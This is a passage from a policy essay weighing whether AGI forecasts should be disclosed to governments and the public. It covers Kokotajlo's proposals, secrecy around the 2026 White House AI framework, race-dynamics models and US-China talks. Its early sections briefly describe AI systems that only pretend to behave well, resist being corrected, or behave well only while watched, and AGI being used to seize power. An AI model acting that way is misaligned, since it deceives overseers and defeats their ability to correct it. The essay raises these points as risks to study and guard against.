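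On Kokotajlo's account, a few dozen people would be responsible for making these systems safe and checking whether they had succeeded. A similarly tiny group of company leaders and selected members of the executive branch would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. They would have to judge whether a system that seemed to behave well was only pretending. They would also face political questions, such as whether the company could use AGI to defeat lawsuits, and whose instructions it should follow if the company and the government disagreed. Fear of leaks would discourage them from consulting many outsiders.

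Kokotajlo argued that even company leaders with bad intentions would want to brief the president. If they didn't, a whistleblower might alarm the White House into closing the project. But if they had already asked the president to help keep the technology from China, the president would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. A confidential briefing could thus protect a developer from scrutiny, which is a serious problem for the idea that telling officials is a safe first step towards telling everyone.

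Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a catastrophe in which the small group wrongly believed that its superhuman AI could be trusted. Some faults in an AI system would make it act to prevent people from finding and fixing them. He expected hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few such faults, and just one could be disastrous. If the AI did follow instructions, the group would have unprecedented power and could use AGI to take over the government, or ask it how to avoid a trial for their own reckless decisions.

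Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify a race, which somebody would win by neglecting safety or by using AGI to seize power. He also thought the best protection against misuse was for good people to build AGI first. He later came to believe that the race was happening anyway, that China's government would learn about AGI whatever the American public knew, and that even good people would find such power tempting. He also decided that there was an option between secrecy and giving everyone the model weights.

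His proposals begin with a public promise by chief executives never to train AGI in secret. Companies would also make voluntary commitments to be open about their systems, and governments would require this openness by regulation or executive order. His examples were:

- Once its systems reach a specified score on certain tests, a company publishes its best internal results on every capability of concern.
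- At least 10,000 outside researchers get monitored access to every model the company still uses internally.
- The company publishes a safety case, meaning its argument that the system will not endanger the public, and keeps it up to date. Employees may criticise it online without asking for approval.

He also endorsed the proposals he had written with Dean Ball. Under these proposals, companies would report new capabilities, publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, open their safety cases to public discussion, and protect whistleblowers.

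Kokotajlo estimated that outside access would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to work on safety. But he expected the same small group to keep making the decisions, after hearing from a wider range of people. His proposals would satisfy premise 5's claim to know much better than its claim to influence, since no outsider would gain a veto.

In much of the essay, Kokotajlo predicted how executives and presidents would behave, and the 3-to-9-month delay was a guess. He conceded that AGI might be hard to hide if a company had to train it on conversations with millions of customers. He was more confident about the danger than about his remedies. Giving 10,000 people access would let some hostile groups learn about new capabilities sooner, but he thought this was acceptable because the most capable foreign governments would probably know already.

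### Was the Manhattan Project hidden from Congress?

Kokotajlo supported this last point with the example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He wrote that the project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

This is mostly right. The Army paid for the Manhattan Project out of large budgets with vague names. In June 1943 a Senate committee chaired by Harry Truman began asking about an enormous plant in Washington State, and the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, persuaded Truman to drop the inquiry. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Soviet intelligence had known about British atomic research since 1941, and the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall later gave it secrets from the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

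Some members of Congress did know. In February 1944 Stimson, the Army's chief of staff George Marshall and the science administrator Vannevar Bush briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives. In June Stimson and Bush briefed four senior senators. The seven came from both parties and helped get the money approved without explaining its purpose to their colleagues. A few members of the House Appropriations Committee visited the project's plant at Oak Ridge in 1945, after one of them had threatened to question the spending in public.

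These briefings strengthen Kokotajlo's case. They mainly helped the project get its money. They did not give Congress control of it, because the seven leaders could not consult outside experts or let their colleagues debate what they had heard. Almost all other Americans did not know about the bomb and so could not even ask whether the secrecy was justified.

Kokotajlo recalled that some Manhattan Project physicists worried the first test might ignite the atmosphere, but concluded from their calculations that it would not. A public debate would hardly have improved their physics, but they were still deciding for everyone alive whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Kokotajlo expected similar arguments inside an AGI project, based less on calculation and more on speculation. Outside opinions would be more useful there, because a small group's judgement is less reliable when it has few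 calculations to rely on.

The Soviet half of the analogy is weaker. Secrecy did have some success abroad, since the Manhattan Project kept its progress from Germany and Japan. The Soviet spies also obtained technical methods, including the design of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test in 1949. This is a good reason to protect methods, as Kokotajlo himself wanted to, but it is little evidence about the effect of announcing a capability.

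Stalin also didn't make the bomb a priority as soon as he knew about it. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how the Soviet programme stayed fairly small during the war, although Stalin's spies were reporting on the American one. He ordered an all-out effort in August 1945, after Hiroshima. China's leaders might likewise read secret reports about American AGI for years and take them seriously only after a public demonstration. So even if Kokotajlo is right that they would find out anyway, an announcement could change what they did.

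### The secret framework of 2026

In one case in 2026, US officials knew much more than the public. An executive order signed in June called for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their most advanced models before release. The White House had finished the framework by the beginning of August, and its staff went over it with invited companies on 4 August.

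The White House did not plan to let outsiders read its AI framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Researchers, allied governments and uninvited companies had to guess how the reviews would work. The order required the government to classify its tests of models' hacking abilities, but left open whether to publish the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported critics' fear that the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start in AI.

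Even the invited companies had limited access. They had suggested changes to a draft, but by September they were "essentially relying on memory", according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Citizens cannot request an executive's recollections the way they can request a document. Officials had also told the government's main AI testing unit to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*.

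Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) objected in the group's account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, with no oversight from Congress or the public. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the administration had then declined to produce the main documents.

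In a letter of 30 October, the government listed 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one record is the seven-page framework and 28 others identify the "trusted partners" who may use a model before its release. The last is a draft executive order, which the government cited as its record of the legal authority for the framework. Officials claimed that disclosure could gravely damage national security, and cited commercial confidentiality and the privacy of legal advice and internal discussion. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

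This was a shallow secret, because the government admitted that it had the documents and gave a reason for withholding each one, so people who objected knew what to object to. American law sometimes lets an agency refuse even to confirm that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. Twenty-eight organisations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked President Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that he might have to withhold parts of it for security, but claimed there was an "unequivocal duty" to disclose its standards, requirements and structure.

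The coalition drew the line in roughly the right place. If the government published its exact tests, a developer could train a model to pass them, and an attacker might learn where models are weak. It is much harder to see how publishing the general standards, or the law that authorises the reviews, would endanger anyone. Premise 5 entitles citizens to know what rules the government has made about a risk to them and where it gets the authority, though not to see every document. Briefing only officials in the executive branch does not give citizens this information.

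Information from a briefing may not reach other officials either. In August, Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four other Democratic senators complained that the standards for judging models were opaque (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set out in law. In October, two Democratic senators were still asking about the industry's influence on the White House's unreleased AI framework (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). As members of the opposition, these senators had political reasons to complain, but the coalition seeking the framework's release included groups from both left and right (Gold, *Left-right coalition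 seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). Gold also reported in that article that smaller and open-source AI companies had mostly been left out of the talks.

The dispute was over how the government reviews models, and anyone could still read forecasts of AGI. The dispute therefore shows more about the second half of premise 5 than the first. Citizens who know that AGI may be near can still have little influence if they cannot see what their government is doing about it.

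### What the public wants

Polls show strong support for regulating AI, but pollsters seldom ask whether people want to hear about AGI. In a UK survey that ControlAI ran with the polling company YouGov, 79 percent supported creating an AI regulator and 87 percent wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them, as García Martínez reported. ControlAI campaigns for strict rules and used the results to persuade politicians, so it had an interest in the answers. In a 2025 US survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, 80 percent preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly.

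Neither result shows that people would object to confidential briefings. Someone who wants proof that a model is safe might be content for a regulator to examine it in private. Nor could a poll settle whether citizens have a moral right to be told. Even if nine people in ten preferred not to think about AGI, the tenth would face the same risk and have the same claim to know. The others' preference would be a reason to publish the information where people can find it rather than press it on everybody.

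Public opinion affects whether private briefings achieve anything. García Martínez found that parliamentarians were more likely to engage with AI when they saw that it mattered to their constituents, and often asked to keep the newspaper articles that ControlAI brought to meetings. One parliamentarian, after hearing about the risks, replied that if a company's system were unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it, because "that is what boards are for!" A politician who believes this can leave a briefing seeing no reason to act, but constituents who have heard the same warning can at least ask why the board should have the final decision.

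## Does telling governments speed up the race?

A government that believes AGI is near may try to build it first, and its rivals might then do the same. Premise 6 of the democratic-preparedness argument holds only if the benefits of disclosure outweigh this risk.

### Why people hear "powerful" before "dangerous"

In January 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, explained on his blog, Cold Takes, how a warning can backfire. Someone who wants a friend to worry about AI has to argue both that it could become extremely powerful within their lifetimes and that building it hastily could be dangerous. The friend won't care about the danger without believing in the power, so the conversation starts with power, which is also easier to understand. The friend is soon convinced that AI could be powerful, decides that people or countries they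 like need to build it first, and starts trying to help them.

The friend has adopted the competition frame, where what matters is who builds powerful AI first, and ignored the caution frame, where everybody could lose by rushing. People worried about competition tend to favour faster development and a tougher foreign policy, while those worried about carelessness tend to favour slowing down and building trust between rival countries.

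Karnofsky had already predicted in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021) that people would overrate competition. He thought people get more excited about helping the good guys beat the bad guys than about avoiding a disaster nobody intends, and that they are too confident about who the good guys are. He also thought people who want their country to win can make money by starting a company or taking a research job, and that people easily fear a hostile government but associate an AI system with its own goals with science fiction like *The Terminator*.

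By 2023 he had seen several significant cases like the friend's story, but he did not feel free to describe them, so nobody else can check them. National security officials worried him most. He thought government culture was preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries and much less interested in dangers to the whole world, such as pandemics. An official who spends each day comparing their country's weapons with a rival's will probably see AGI as another weapon when told it may be near.

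This is a serious problem for the democratic-preparedness argument, because a bare forecast of AGI conveys that powerful AI matters enormously and may come soon, which Karnofsky lists among the messages that are risky to spread on their own. Adding that AI is dangerous doesn't help much, since people take "dangerous" to imply "powerful". Officials who hear only vague warnings, and don't know why an AI system might turn against people, may also relax once the visible incidents stop, even if the systems have only learned to behave well while someone is watching.

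Karnofsky published his views anyway and gave his reasons in footnotes. He thought that if nobody had tried to raise awareness, the world would have almost no awareness of the major risks and no community of people working on them. It might have more time before anyone built dangerous AI, but he thought it would be worse off on balance.

He also took precautions. He called his series of essays "the most important century" partly because a whole century would sound less exciting to the people he was worried about. He discussed misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, before discussing how soon transformative AI might arrive. He ended the series by arguing against being too eager to act. He accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them. He did not claim to have got all the trade-offs right.

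Someone who expects AGI in three years cannot copy all of this, because talking about the century would be misleading. But they can explain the danger before giving the date. Karnofsky most wanted people to spread the message that AI could harm the people who build it, which is a reason for caution even if a listener cares only about their own country. He thought getting this across took sustained conversation with people who already trusted the speaker. A minister might have that kind of conversation over a series of briefings, but would not get it from a headline about AGI in 2027.

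### How knowledge can make a race more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) formalized the worry about races in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters more for winning than cutting corners does.

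A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

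Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Each of the n teams then wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more to it than a rival's win, so it gains εes/μ from the cut. It also loses ε/n, because it would have won with probability 1/n anyway and its AI is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, both choose s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

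If each team learns its own capability, x, but not its rival's, then in the same example each team chooses a safety level of s = x/2, so weak teams take the biggest risks. The stronger team still wins. Its capability averages 2/3, so its safety level averages 1/3 and the risk rises to 67 percent.

If both teams know everything, the leader can only afford a safety level equal to its lead. If it took more care than that, the weaker team could win by cutting its own precautions and would still have some chance of building a working AI. The lead averages 1/3, so the risk is again 67 percent. These are the results for this example and two others, all with μ = 1:

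| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity (e = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, full enmity (e = 1) | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, half enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row the teams are safest when they know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues called this an information hazard, after Bostrom's earlier paper.

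The information in the model is about the teams' capabilities, not when AGI will arrive, and the model contains no dates. The number of teams is fixed and every team understands the danger from the start, so the model doesn't cover the possibility that warning a government might bring a new team into the race or teach an existing one about the danger. The closest it comes to Campos's fear is its comparison of two teams with three. With full enmity and no information, adding the third team raises the risk from 50 to 67 percent.

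However, a forecast can also reveal information about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues counted a team's progress towards AI as information about its capability. They also thought that AI researchers in 2013 were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Rivals could therefore learn something dangerous from a forecast based on a company's unreleased results, namely that AI is easier to build than they had thought. They would learn much less from a forecast based on published trends.

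The left-hand column also no longer applies, because frontier developers now know a great deal about what their own systems can do. That roughly leaves the other two columns. With full enmity, private knowledge and everybody knowing everything are equally dangerous in these examples, though private knowledge is safer when skill matters more. With half enmity, the teams are safer when everybody knows everything. Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, and noted that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach.

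### Is racing always a mistake?

Warning governments is harmful in this way only if it is bad for them to race. Michael Kuiken, a member of a commission that advises Congress on China, told Axios (2025) that he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". Many people who worry about AI would agree with him. A lead can also give the leader more time. In the race model with full information and full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.2 runs an 80 percent risk of disaster, and one with a lead of 0.6 runs a 40 percent risk. Buchanan defended chip controls on similar grounds, saying that the United States could use its lead to work on safety.

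The usual argument against racing is that if nobody can control the system, the winner shares in the disaster and it hardly matters which country builds it. Karnofsky recommended two essays, *Killer Apps* and *Technology Roulette*, that try to persuade policymakers that military superiority is not the same as security. A lead is also useful only if the leader stops to use it, and a government that entered the race out of fear of a rival will find it hard to stop while the rival is still advancing. Leads can be short too, as when the Soviet Union copied the American bomb in only four years.

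An American crash programme could also create a rival. If China's leaders have not decided to pursue AGI at all costs, the programme would give them a strong reason to do so. Each side would then have evidence that it was right to hurry. In Grace's game, a player's best move is often to copy the other, so one government's mistaken belief that its rival is building AGI can be enough to make both build it.

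Much of this dispute depends on how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. If it is easy, a careful winner and a hasty one will both end up with a system that does what they want, so what matters is who wins. If it is very hard, racing is close to suicidal. Karnofsky cited an informal survey of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some put the danger from unsafe AI below 5 percent and others put it above 95 percent. He took both views seriously, and pointed out that a cautious person might even favour haste now so that one country could get far enough ahead to slow down later.

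An official might therefore understand the whole case and still choose to compete. Better explanations would only prevent the racing that comes from hearing only part of the message, and nobody knows what share of racing that is.

### What if the race would happen anyway?

The usual reply to Karnofsky is that rivals were racing regardless of what anyone told governments. Kokotajlo came to believe this, and Christiano thought that the people pushing hardest were the least sensitive to published information. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, the columnist Thorbecke (2026) observed that American AI leaders often say China leaves them no choice, but that since ChatGPT the fiercest pressure on them seems to have come from one another. In January 2023, one of Karnofsky's readers stopped worrying that LinkedIn posts about AI risk would inspire people to speed up research,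 because everybody there had already seen dozens of posts about ChatGPT.

A simple inequality shows how much this reply has to establish. Suppose a specialist is deciding whether to tell a group of officials that AGI may be near. Let p be the chance that they prepare as a result, and B the reduction in the risk of catastrophe if they do. Let q be the chance that they race, and C the risk that their racing adds. Finally, let m be the share of that racing that would happen regardless. On these terms, the specialist should tell them if

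pB > q(1 − m)C.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that telling officials creates a 30 percent chance that they prepare, which would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and a 50 percent chance that they race, which would raise it by 6. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. If none of the racing would have happened otherwise, the expected harm is 0.5 × 6 = 3 points, and silence is better. If 80 percent of it would have happened anyway, the expected harm falls to 0.6 points, and telling is better. Telling is better whenever more than half of the racing would have happened anyway (m > 0.5).

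The break-even value of m is 1 − pB/(qC). Only the ratio of p to q matters, so officials who ignore the warning don't affect the result. The choice of audience matters a great deal. If defence officials have a 10 percent chance of preparing and an 80 percent chance of racing, then with the same B and C, telling them is worthwhile only if at least about 90 percent of the racing would happen anyway. If legislators who deal with unemployment have a 40 percent chance of preparing and a 20 percent chance of racing, telling them is worthwhile even if m is zero. In practice, it is hard to tell the legislators without the defence officials hearing about it.

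People who say that the race would happen anyway often forget to ask whether preparation would too. If officials were bound to learn about AGI from somebody else, some of them would have prepared without the warning. If half of the preparation in the original example would have happened regardless, the benefit of telling is only 0.75 points, and m has to exceed 0.75. Proponents of disclosure therefore need to show that racing would go ahead without disclosure but preparation would not. There is a reasonable case for this, because companies make money by racing and few people are paid to prepare, but it is a stronger claim than "the race was happening anyway".

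The right value of m also depends on who is racing. For frontier developers, it was probably close to 1 by the middle of 2023. For the US government it was much lower, and for a state with few chips and no large AI company it may have been close to zero, although that state could not have added much to the race. Campos was writing about governments at the end of 2022, when m was probably at its lowest, so his fear could have been reasonable then even if Kokotajlo's reply was right in 2025.

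The inequality covers only risk. It leaves out citizens' claim to be informed, which would be another reason to tell governments and the public even when the two sides are equal.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended almost exactly what Campos had feared. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made 32 recommendations. The first of the ten most important was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted Congress to authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the AI industry's supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the military procurement system. All twelve commissioners, from both parties, voted for the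 report.

The Commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half describes something closer to superintelligence than to AGI. So the commissioners were asking Congress to race towards something that many AI researchers were unsure how to control, and their recommendation included no plan for controlling it.

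Kuiken told Axios that he had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners. When the interviewer asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, he mostly talked about who should own it, saying he would rather the US government had this capability than China's. He added that there were definitely risks along the way and that people would have to confront them. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, was not troubled by the light regulation of AI. He said he would be more worried if the country were "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

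This is a clear example of the competition frame. Kuiken had been national security adviser to Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, and according to his biography from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, he had played a key role in setting up the Senate's AI Insight Forums. One of those forums, in December 2023, was partly about "doomsday scenarios", so he had ample opportunity to hear the caution frame. This suggests that a fuller explanation does not always work, and that q may stay high among security officials even when specialists do everything Karnofsky advised.

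It is much less clear that warnings about AI led to the recommendation. Kuiken said that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed", which anyone could have learned from the companies' own announcements. He also argued that the United States should always assume that China might be further ahead than US intelligence agencies believed. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). A journalist who went through the full 793-page report found that it mentioned AGI only in the passages that recommend racing to build it, and that it gave no evidence for Helberg's claim. China had announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its targets were for the size of the industry.

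One forecast of AGI may have had some influence on the Commission's recommendation. Five months before the Commission's report, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* urged the United States to stay ahead of China and predicted that the government would end up running its own AGI project. The recommendation doesn't cite him, so the link is only a guess. If it exists, it suggests that the effect of disclosing short timelines depends partly on what else the forecaster says, because Aschenbrenner also made the case for competing in the same essays.

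All of this would have happened even if the people most worried about safety had stayed silent, because officials would still have heard the forecast, mostly from people who wanted to win the race.

### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, the day after his second inauguration, Donald Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The companies said they planned to spend up to $500 billion over four years on American data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. Trump called China a competitor, said he wanted to keep the technology in the United States, and offered to use emergency declarations to help the companies get enough electricity.

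Private investors were to provide the money for Stargate, although it looks like a government joining the race. The companies had already made most of the decisions. Builders had started work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, in 2024. In March of that year, journalists had reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were discussing a supercomputer, also called Stargate, that might cost $100 billion. For spending like this, m is close to 1, because the companies would have built data centres whatever specialists told the government about AGI.

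The president's support may still have sped up construction a little. If it did, the most likely cause is the companies' own lobbying, since they had already asked the Biden White House for more electricity. The government would then have accelerated the race, as Campos predicted, but at the urging of people building AGI rather than people warning about it.

### What members of Congress say

The Commission's members are specialists in competing with China, so one would expect them to favour competition. *What Washington Says About AGI*, posted online in January 2026, covers a broader group, the current members of Congress. It used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for every member's public statements about AI, at a cost of about $300. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity as a whole, and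 how far competition with China shaped their position.

For 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, Claude found no substantial quotes about AI. The author judged that roughly 20 of the others took AGI seriously. Of the 21 listed, seven were mainly or only worried about losing a race with China. One, Representative Nancy Mace, said that if the United States fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". The author considered the other 14 at least partly concerned about safety, though only tentatively for some. Representative Dan Crenshaw, for example, was only "maybe" in this group, and Representative Nathaniel Moran was also very focused on China.

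Members of both parties took AGI seriously, but their reactions differed partly along party lines. Six of the seven members who were preoccupied with China were Republicans. The 14 who were at least partly concerned about safety were nine Democrats, four Republicans and the independent senator Bernie Sanders. Three of the most safety-minded members had some technical training: Bill Foster used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer was studying for a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies. This fits Karnofsky's view that the danger of AI is harder to understand than its power. It could also be that people who already find AI interesting are more likely both to study it and to worry about it.

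If these members are typical, the inequality favours telling Congress. Two of them were at least partly concerned about safety for every one who mainly wanted to beat China. If p and q are in that ratio, and B and C keep their invented values, telling is better even if none of the racing would have happened otherwise. But the author listed only eight of the 14 as concerned about safety without qualification. If only those eight count, telling is better only if m exceeds about 5 percent.

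This calculation is fragile because politicians can talk about safety without preparing for anything. Senator Chris Murphy worried largely about jobs and the spiritual effects of AI, and Senator Josh Hawley objected to what he called "the transhumanist revolution". Neither worry necessarily leads to the policies that Karnofsky had in mind. One reader who had recently started working in politics warned that the politicians who speak most clearly about a problem sometimes vote against every bill that would address it. Members of Congress also don't run the Defense Department, where a decision to race would matter most.

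The measurements are also rough. The author checked many of the quotations, found very few errors, and thought the scores were reasonable, but conceded that scores from an AI judge are noisy. Different instructions might have produced a different list. A member could also hold firm views about AGI without having expressed them anywhere a web search would find.

Above all, the survey records only what members said at one time, so it can't show what they would have said if nobody had warned them. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, both listed as safety-minded, had heard Toner and Saunders testify about AGI in September 2024, but they had organized that hearing because they were already worried about AI. To measure the effect of a warning, somebody would have to record members' beliefs before and after a briefing and compare any change with that of similar members who weren't briefed.

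### Washington and Beijing start talking

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin an official dialogue on AI, according to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Their governments had not held one since May 2024. If warnings mostly pushed governments to see AI as a competition, the United States and China should have become less willing to talk about it.

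After Xi met Trump in Washington that September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet by November, and a channel for either government to contact the other about an AI incident. "Super intelligence" was Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so it didn't mean that they had agreed to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and also agreed to speed up work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

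The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. The agreement would be useful whether or not AGI is near, and it doesn't limit how powerful either country's AI may become. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

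The people who had spent three years warning about AGI do not deserve credit for these talks. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Officials who had watched recent AI incidents did not need a forecast to persuade them that something could go wrong. When Xiao explained why talks were needed, he mentioned the pace of AI development and the growing number of incidents involving advanced systems. The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, likewise thought that faster development and recent incidents in which AI systems had gone rogue made the timing critical.

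Warnings may have helped indirectly. Before the dialogue, ThePrint reported that employees of leading American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were calling for the industry to pace its development of the most advanced systems. In the same article, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said the Chinese side was concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough, and that both sides wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis. Officials who already knew the arguments about losing control of AI may have understood the incidents faster, though nobody has published evidence that they did.

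The talks don't show that either government had given up racing. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, in the same interview in which he described the agreement, Bessent said American companies needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between the agreement and the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war, and kept building missiles for another two decades.

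## What if the forecast is wrong?

A minister who spends heavily on preparing for AGI will look foolish if it does not arrive for another 30 years. Premise 1 of the democratic-preparedness argument is only that AGI may be near, but people who hear a warning tend to remember the date. By the end of 2026, forecasts for AGI ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century.

### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

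Much of the case for early dates rests on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that continued, models would manage tasks that take a person a working year (about 2,000 hours) after a little over six more doublings, in the autumn of 2028.

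Measurement errors would not move that date much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human task times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If the true horizon were 12 hours instead of 27, the working-year milestone would come about four months later.

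It is less certain that the trend will continue, or that it measures the right thing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks also favour work that a computer can check, because developers can train models on such work most easily. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its own capabilities index, on real tasks from its office. None met the standard it expects of an employee, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2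 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

The sharpest criticism came in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compared estimates based on METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI did their own staff's work. The estimated length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If AI's performance on real work were improving at the rate in METR's data, a factor of 33 would amount to a delay of about 18 months. But Naam also found that the task length in OpenAI's internal figures grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continued, the delay would keep getting longer.

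Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, expects the earliest dates. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, although METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had earlier put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50 percent, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, another co-founder, expected AGI within two to three years.

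Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, has a median of 2040 for full automation. Patel (2026) interviewed him and Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The latest dates come from a panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events).

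| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers so good that a company would choose them, working alone, over the best human team without AI | Probably 2027 |
| Shane Legg | An AI agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
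| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Panel's superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
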